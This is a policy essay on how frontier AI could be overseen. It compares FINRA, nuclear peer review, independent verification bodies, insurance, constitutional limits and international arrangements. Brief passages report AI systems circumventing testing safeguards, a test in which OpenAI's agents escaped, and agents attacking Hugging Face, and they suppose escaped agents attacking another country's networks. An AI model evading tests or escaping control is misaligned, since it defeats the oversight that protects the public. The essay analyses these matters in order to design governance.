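The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it through fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA at each step.

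| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing a rule | FINRA's staff draft it and its board approves it. Board members from outside the industry outnumber those from inside |
| Approving the rule | The SEC publishes it, invites comments, and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative |
| Punishing a firm | FINRA's staff bring a case before a FINRA hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm |
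| Hearing appeals | A FINRA appeals council, then the SEC, which examines the case afresh, then a federal appeals court |

Suppose a similar body for AI proposed adopting developer A's limit, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Developer B could raise objections with the supervising agency, which could reject or change the limit. If the agency approved it, B's duty to comply would come from a public decision, even though A had suggested the number.

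FINRA's record is mixed. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined the firm from which Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. They missed it partly because the fraud was in an advisory business that FINRA considered outside its powers. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, also missed the fraud despite detailed warnings.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws lessons from financial regulation in *Financial Crises Teach Us…* (Steele, 2026), an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank. He concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. This seems right for AI, where a self-regulatory body like FINRA could run routine tests well and still miss the rare failure that matters most.

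### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies and gives the plant a grade, which INPO shares with the industry's chief executives.

No law requires a company to follow the advice of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). But the industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and takes INPO's grades into account, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

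In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how much INPO depends on this support. INPO understood the problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania well and had criticised the plant for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. After the closure, INPO told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

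AI developers would find it hard to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the 1980s most American nuclear companies had regional monopolies, so they could show one another their methods without losing customers. They also feared that a second serious accident after Three Mile Island, at any plant, would close all their plants. AI developers may come to share that fear, but a developer would still be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine how it trains its models.

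INPO also keeps its reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC did not have to release to the public the reports INPO had given it voluntarily. Confidentiality encourages staff to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO was too lenient.

### Hassabis's proposal and its rivals

On 14 July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. Under his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, industry would provide most of its funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

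The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test models for risks such as hacking, biological threats and deception. It would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

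At first, developers would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently published their own plans. The table draws on Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

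| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for the plan | FINRA | The Federal Aviation Administration | The International Atomic Energy Agency, among others |
| Who would assess models | A standards body that industry funds and government oversees | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects | A US-led international forum that includes governments and independent experts |
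| Power over developers | Voluntary reviews, later a compulsory test for the US market | Compulsory testing, with government power to block a release from the start | Access to technology and markets only for companies and countries that follow the rules |

All three leaders want outsiders to test frontier models. Amodei would give the government the final decision immediately, whereas Hassabis would begin with a voluntary stage. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide when to make the tests compulsory. If the developers that fund the body could delay that decision, the voluntary stage might last for years.

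The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found a similar gap in a separate proposal for federal legislation, in which OpenAI described the part that would override state laws in far more detail than the institutions that would assess models.

Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. An agreement between developers to slow down would carry a serious antitrust risk, but a body under close federal supervision might avoid much of that risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commission rates because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates. Developers would need a similar law from Congress.

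The Trump administration soon considered creating an AI watchdog modeled on FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Wallstreetcn's Chinese report, citing Bloomberg, adds that the new body would have reported to the SEC. The plan stalled, and the companies then designed their Standards Authority without the federal supervision that gives FINRA's rules their force.

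### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has developed a different approach called regulatory markets. The government sets a target, such as a yearly disaster risk below 1 in 10,000. Private regulators propose ways to meet it and apply for licences. Every developer has to buy oversight from one of them, and the government revokes the licence of a regulator that gets poor results. Competition is supposed to reward private regulators for finding better and cheaper methods.

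This approach works best when the government can measure results. If a private regulator oversaw factories, officials could count the injuries. Disasters from AI should be too rare for that. Suppose a private regulator oversees five developers for ten years. If each developer's models carry an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a disaster each year, the chance of seeing no disaster is about 95%. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, it is about 99.5%. Officials would most likely see no disaster either way, so they would have to examine the regulator's methods.

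Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the Trump White House, proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that meets a licensed private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause with its models. The nonprofit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation, in which the private bodies are called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

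Hadfield would require B to hire a private regulator, while Ball would let B refuse, though B would then have less protection in court than A. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* combines the two approaches, with compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for ordinary injuries and property damage.

### What a certificate requires or protects

Legislators have now tried several versions of the idea. The table compares a federal bill, a failed Californian bill and a law in Connecticut.

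| | Must developers take part? | What certification does in court | Who can stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, before Congress | The largest must hire an IVO | Gives developers no special protection | The secretary of commerce, in an emergency |
| California's SB 813, failed in 2026 | No | Would have shielded developers from some claims | The bill's incentive was legal protection, not a power to stop models |
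| Connecticut's pilot, from October 2027 | No | Gives developers evidence to use in some private lawsuits | The pilot creates no such power |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two main levels of duty for AI developers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it had done so. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Members of Congress introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

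The IVO system would work as follows.

1. An applicant shows the Commerce Department its tests and methods. To license it, officials must find that the methods are adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models it uses only internally.
3. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer can't quietly change the report first.
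4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems. The IVO then has seven days to state whether that is enough.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.
6. The secretary can suspend the model's development, internal use or release. An initial order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, which the secretary can renew. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to prison.

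This would give the IVO's warning weight, but the bill doesn't directly require B to follow the IVO's advice. B could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to answer its report, but it might comply by answering that it planned to do very little. The Commerce Department must write rules on when corrections become compulsory, and those rules could require B to do more.

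The bill also sets a weak standard. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and B's model brings $15 billion a year in benefits. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 means an expected loss of $10 billion a year, so B's model passes, although its risk is ten times A's limit. Two honest IVOs could also disagree about whether a model passes because they valued its benefits differently.

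A well-funded start-up with no customers could avoid the main duties, as under California's SB 53. The department may raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them.

The bill would override many state rules on AI transparency, audits and incident reports, probably including much of California's SB 53. It would not protect developers from victims' lawsuits, but people could sue an IVO over a catastrophe only for deaths or serious injuries that it caused by wilful misconduct. A careless IVO could therefore lose its licence without having to compensate anyone.

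California's SB 813 would have given AI developers a shield from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general, as *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, explains. If a certified model had then helped a hacker shut down a hospital, the hospital could have lost its claim against the developer because a private certifier had made a mistake.

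Connecticut chose a milder incentive. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations, each of which must propose its own definition of acceptable risk for the harms it covers. A certified developer sued over an injury or property damage within the certificate's scope can show the certificate to the court, but the judge or jury can still decide that the developer was careless.

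The certificate does not protect a developer against the state. It also gives no protection if the developer acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make corrections the IVO required. The pilot ends in March 2031, but the state has to evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts. That may be long enough to learn whether companies take part, but probably not whether certification makes models safer.

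### When developers choose and pay their judges

LawAI's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Credit ratings show the danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and could switch agencies if they expected a better rating elsewhere. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

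The threat of losing a government licence may not stop an independent verification organisation (IVO) from passing a model that should fail. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from each of four developers. If it fails one developer's model, that developer will switch to another IVO, and the first will lose $20 million a year. If it passes the model and officials find out that it should have failed, the IVO will lose its licence and all $80 million. Passing the model is therefore more profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

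*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists worked with the state regulator on a randomised trial of 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. The other half had a new system:

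- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' accuracy.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than skill or character. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

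The trial is unusually strong evidence that an inspector's honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks the inspector. It can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together. AI would be a harder case because a second assessment of a frontier model could take weeks and need access to the same secrets, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney again the next day. There may also be only a handful of qualified IVOs.

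The FRONTIER Act includes only part of the Gujarat remedy. It requires conflict-of-interest rules and lets the Commerce Department order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, but the developer still hires the IVO. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether an outside checker is independent of the company's money as well as its management. An IVO that B hires and pays would fail that test.

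Legislators could fix this with a few changes. Developers could pay fees into a public fund, and officials could assign each developer a qualified IVO at random for a fixed term. A second IVO could repeat some assessments without warning. Officials could still have IVOs compete on accuracy instead of leniency by giving more work to those whose findings proved accurate.

### Making insurers care

LawAI would prefer to require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would also receive the developer's money, but it would have to pay if it underestimated the risk, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse to cover a reckless release. If a developer needed insurance to operate, that refusal could stop the release.

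Private pressure for audits could grow even without such a law. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs an institute that promotes AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that large business customers may demand them. Insurers may also have a commercial interest in audits, since the AI Underwriting Company helps fund the institute.

Insurance gives weak incentives to prevent losses larger than the policy covers. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and a model has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve that chance. It would save society $50 million a year in expected losses but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to demand it.

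Raising the required cover to $100 billion would fix the incentive only if someone sold such a policy, and Anthropic has warned its investors that insurers may be unable to offer one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers also often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

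Compulsory insurance could still improve protection against frequent, affordable losses such as ransomware. For disasters that nobody can insure, someone other than the insurer has to inspect the developer, and the insurer may need the inspector's findings to set its premiums.

### What the US Constitution allows

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. The main precedent is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the companies that produced two-thirds of the country's coal set maximum working hours for the whole industry, by agreement with representatives of most miners. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies could use public power against their competitors. A law that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set a rival's risk limit would have the same fault.

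Congress passed a revised coal law, and the Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The law let industry boards propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. Private bodies may therefore help regulate an industry if a public agency keeps control.

Recent cases have tested how much control a government agency must have over a private rule-maker. A 2020 law created a private authority to make safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the arrangement because the FTC couldn't change the authority's rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking but rejected the enforcement system, because the authority could investigate and punish people with too little supervision. The Sixth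 and Eighth Circuits upheld both parts.

FINRA tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that could have put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that this was probably unconstitutional. It ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to ask for a review had passed, but let FINRA continue its own hearing.

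In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company helps run the programme, but the Court found that a federal agency makes the important decisions. The Court then told the Fifth and Eighth Circuits to reconsider their horse-racing cases in light of that ruling.

A private standards body for AI would therefore be safest with the following kinds of supervision:

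- An agency approves the body's standards and can change them without waiting for the body to propose a change.
- The agency reviews any decision to expel a developer or ban its model permanently before the decision takes effect. A short delay while the agency considers the case would be easier to defend, because the developer could still release the model afterwards.
- Competing developers don't control the board, and their employees take no part in decisions about a rival's model.

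Careful supervision could slow the body down. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed FINRA rule, while Hassabis wants to update AI tests about every three months. Congress could let technical updates take effect immediately and allow the supervising agency to suspend them, as it does for some routine FINRA rules.

The FRONTIER Act would probably raise fewer constitutional problems than Hassabis's compulsory stage, because its IVOs assess and report but only the secretary of commerce can suspend a model. B's worst-case penalty therefore depends on a political appointee.

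### Independence from the president

The law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that this dependence on political appointees is a reason to avoid an AI agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), he writes that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the president's control.

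Gadinis would instead have an independent board write a safety standard for developers and outside auditors check compliance. His example is international accounting. Professional bodies set up a standards committee in 1973, which for many years resembled a club. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members had to give up their ties to accounting firms. A foundation pays them, so they don't depend directly on the companies that use the rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

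A board like this would be harder for a president to control than an agency, because the president couldn't dismiss its members. It could also keep a standard stable when the government changed. But by Gadinis's own account, the accounting board became independent only after the SEC, a public authority, had pushed the profession into reform by refusing to recognise the rules of the board's predecessor.

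Auditors need supervision too. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the accounting firms that audit public companies, because the profession had failed to police itself. AI auditors would also be tempted to please their clients, and there is less agreement about how to measure what they would be checking.

Under the constitutional cases, a private board's standard can bind B only if a public agency can reject or change it. This creates a further difficulty for Gadinis, because a president who controls the agency can influence its decision. A private board can't remove this influence, but it can make it more visible. To overrule the board's published standard, the agency would have to give reasons and defend them in court, which is harder than quietly instructing its own staff.

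Congress could therefore divide the work. An independent board would write the tests, auditors whom developers neither choose nor pay directly would run them, and a public agency would decide, subject to appeal, whether to stop a model. A president could still appoint someone who ignored a warning, but the board and the auditors would already have recorded it.

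## Developers in other countries

A national authority can only give orders to companies within its jurisdiction. Suppose Congress created an agency that could block unsafe models, and developer B trained its models in Beijing. The agency could stop B from selling a model to American customers, but it couldn't stop B from training the model or publishing its weights. Anyone, including people in the United States, could then download the weights and run the model. A law against using the model would deter hospitals and banks but not criminals.

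The best open-weight models come from China and are close behind the best closed ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their hacking ability has also caught up quickly. In July, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, exploited 32% of 41 flaws in browser software, while American frontier models averaged 76.2%, according to Forkast (2026). By November, K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, in the UK institute's tests.

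That suggests a gap of about five months in hacking ability, though the evidence is narrow. If that estimate is right, an American rule that keeps a dangerous ability behind a filter gives defenders about five months to prepare before attackers can download something similar.

### How a rule can cross a border

| Route | Whom it binds | How officials could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of market access | Any developer that sells in the country, wherever it trains | Tests and documents that the developer must submit, and checks on app stores and cloud services |
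| Export controls on chips | Companies that sell, ship or resell chips | Customs checks, visits to data centres and location checks on the chips |
| Shared technical standards | Nobody, until a law or contract requires them | National inspectors or customers test the product |
| Mutual recognition of assessments | The participating authorities, which accept one another's findings | The authorities audit one another's assessors |
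| A treaty with inspection | The states that join, which must then pass laws for their developers | International inspectors visit the sites |

The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, so it relies on foreign developers wanting access to that market. That leverage works best on companies that need the market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

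Governments may have some control over open weights because the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, more than a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips provides. Many users would have to rent computers from a cloud company, and a government could forbid cloud companies to host unapproved models. A well-funded criminal group could still buy the hardware or rent it abroad.

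Export controls put pressure on B but don't require it to meet any safety standard. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. With fewer chips, B can train more slowly and still release an unsafe model. The controls would act as a safety rule only if they allowed B to buy chips on the condition that it passed a safety audit.

Smuggled chips are hard to trace, but a trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

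Technical standards can spread without such pressure. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In May 2024 several governments, though not China's, agreed to link their AI safety institutes and build "complementarity and interoperability" between their technical work, according to the UK government.

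Under mutual recognition, American and European regulators already accept one another's inspections of many drug factories, so a factory doesn't need two visits. For AI, a country could accept another's measurements but decide for itself whether a system is safe enough, because the two countries may tolerate different levels of risk.

Governments can also assess a foreign model together. In July the British and American testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model much less capable at hacking than the most recent frontier models. If the centres had found the opposite, neither could have ordered Moonshot to keep the weights private.

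### Lessons from aviation and atomic energy

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets common safety standards for aircraft, crews and airports, which national regulators apply. A country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, and countries must recognise one another's aircraft certificates that meet the minimum standards.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national regulators but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, so penalties come from other countries. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that Mexico's regulator didn't meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, after the regulator had improved. The restriction gave Mexico a commercial reason to follow the international standard without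 an international body having to force it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites only in countries that have agreed to it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, seal containers and install cameras. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

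Both systems rely on physical facts that are missing or weaker in AI.

| What the system relies on | The position in AI |
|---|---|
| **ICAO:** an aircraft has to land, so the destination country can refuse it | A country can block a hosted service, but weights cross the border as a file |
| **ICAO:** aircraft designs stay in use for decades | Developers may replace a model within months |
| **IAEA:** a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure | Frontier training needs many chips, which inspectors can count, but finished weights can be copied without using up anything scarce |
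| **IAEA:** the material has few civilian uses | The same chips can train a dangerous model or run an office assistant |

The IAEA comparison also has a political weakness. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons and doesn't require them to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. An AI agency that exempted the same countries would be unable to require full inspections of most of the leading developers.

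A better precedent for those two countries is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. They destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, which shows that rivals with little trust can accept close inspection. Such an arrangement can still end, as this one did in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

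### The statements of September 2026

Governments and AI companies made several proposals for international rules during the week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The broadest proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), was a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. It cites recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards".

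The signatories of a call on frontier AI control, published by the Dutch government, want compulsory testing before release, involving qualified outside experts. They also want governments to adopt common standards and share incident reports, and they ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

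The statement created no legal duty, even for its signatories. They could give it some force by making the same test a condition of sale in all their markets, and they would not need American or Chinese consent to do so.

OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards, Reuters reported on 22 September in *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). The request did not bind anyone, and Chinese developers could reasonably distrust work led by the government with the most influence over OpenAI.

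The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). A safety case rests on a similar presumption. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman also called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out a model with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. Altman's promise to slow down arguably gave OpenAI a moral duty to do so, but it did not give its rivals one.

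The Security Council can create legal duties for every country. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require every state to review frontier models, but the United States and China could each veto it. In 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

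At the same meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting more modestly, with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Only the talks between the United States and China that week produced a commitment between governments. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to their announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the presidents' summit still ended without a formal AI agreement.

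At most, the announcement commits the two governments to talk and to open the channel. It places no duty on developers and doesn't specify which incidents either side must report or how soon. Washington and Moscow likewise set up a hotline in 1963 but didn't agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that risked a nuclear detonation. An AI agreement could require a similar warning within hours if one country's agents escaped and attacked the other's networks.

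### What Chinese law already requires

China's 2023 measures on generative AI regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

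China controls releases more tightly than the United States, which has no general approval requirement. But the Chinese assessment concentrates on content. Guidance published in 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and sets a minimum of 2,000 questions for companies' tests of their models. The measures don't cover research or internal use that provides no service to the Chinese public, so they probably wouldn't have applied to a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

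A government-backed Chinese framework from 2025 recognises the dangers of loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The final rules might cover open models if officials treated publishing weights as an export. China could also add tests of hacking or biological knowledge to its existing assessment without creating a new agency.

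### Why Moonshot trimmed its own model

Moonshot limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro although no American developer's safety case required it to. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this ability rose as the company trained the model further. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general data and security exercises in later training, and removed both from the version it planned to publish.

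Moonshot then tested the effect by giving each model three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working attack. The score for Kimi K3 in the table comes from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

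The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still succeeded more than twice as often as its predecessor, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders check old software that few people review. The Chinese government proposed its export controls only about a week before the launch, so they probably didn't prompt the removal, unless Moonshot knew about them in advance.

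This is real restraint, and it counts against the idea that Chinese developers will publish whatever they can build. Its main weakness is that it relies on a comparison with closed models, whose owners can filter requests and ban users. Moonshot can do neither once people run Kimi themselves, so it can stay behind the frontier and still give attackers an ability they couldn't previously use freely.

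The rule also lets Moonshot publish a stronger model each time an American developer releases one, and an American slowdown would hold Moonshot back if it followed the rule. But the company adopted the rule while it was behind, when following it required little sacrifice, and can drop it at any time.

### Do domestic rules hand over the lead?

Critics of strict domestic rules argue that these rules delay careful developers while foreign rivals continue, so the world would get the same dangerous models from companies that the strictest regulators can't reach. Amodei accepts part of this argument, which is one of his reasons for opposing a general pause.

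How much a rule costs depends on whether it delays releases or stops development. Suppose American developers lead by five months.

- If a review delays each release by two months while work on the next model continues, the lead in released models falls to three months and stays there.
- If developers must stop work for two months after every six, they make only three-quarters of their former progress. A rival that keeps its pace catches up in about 20 months.

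The second figure may be too pessimistic, because rivals also learn from American models and published research, so they have less to copy if the leaders slow down.

American developers also have more computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Amodei thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead. He wants to keep the chip controls while negotiating with China, but these two aims may conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that American officials kept chip controls out of the September talks. Leaving them out made it easier to discuss incidents, but the United States couldn't offer chips in return for safety commitments.

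The United States and China both have an interest in preventing accidents. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Preventing accidents is a stronger reason for warnings and safer testing than for limits on capability, because each country may still gain by getting ahead.

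Such limits would need verification. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The chips would use tens of megawatts of power, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding the site, but they would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could check these records against the developer's account of its training.

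If a forbidden project used 2% of a country's declared chips, a random check of 100 declared chips would have an 87% chance of including at least one used by the project. But inspectors can't sample chips that a country has hidden, and later training that makes an existing model more dangerous may need far fewer chips. Verification therefore looks feasible for the largest training runs and much harder for smaller ones.

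The objection about foreign rivals is weakest against rules that take developers little time to follow, such as isolating dangerous tests from the internet. Rules that protect model weights from theft can even preserve a lead, because a rival that steals the best model catches up at once. The objection is much stronger against a limit that would hold back American models for a year, unless China accepts a similar limit and each country can verify that the other is complying.
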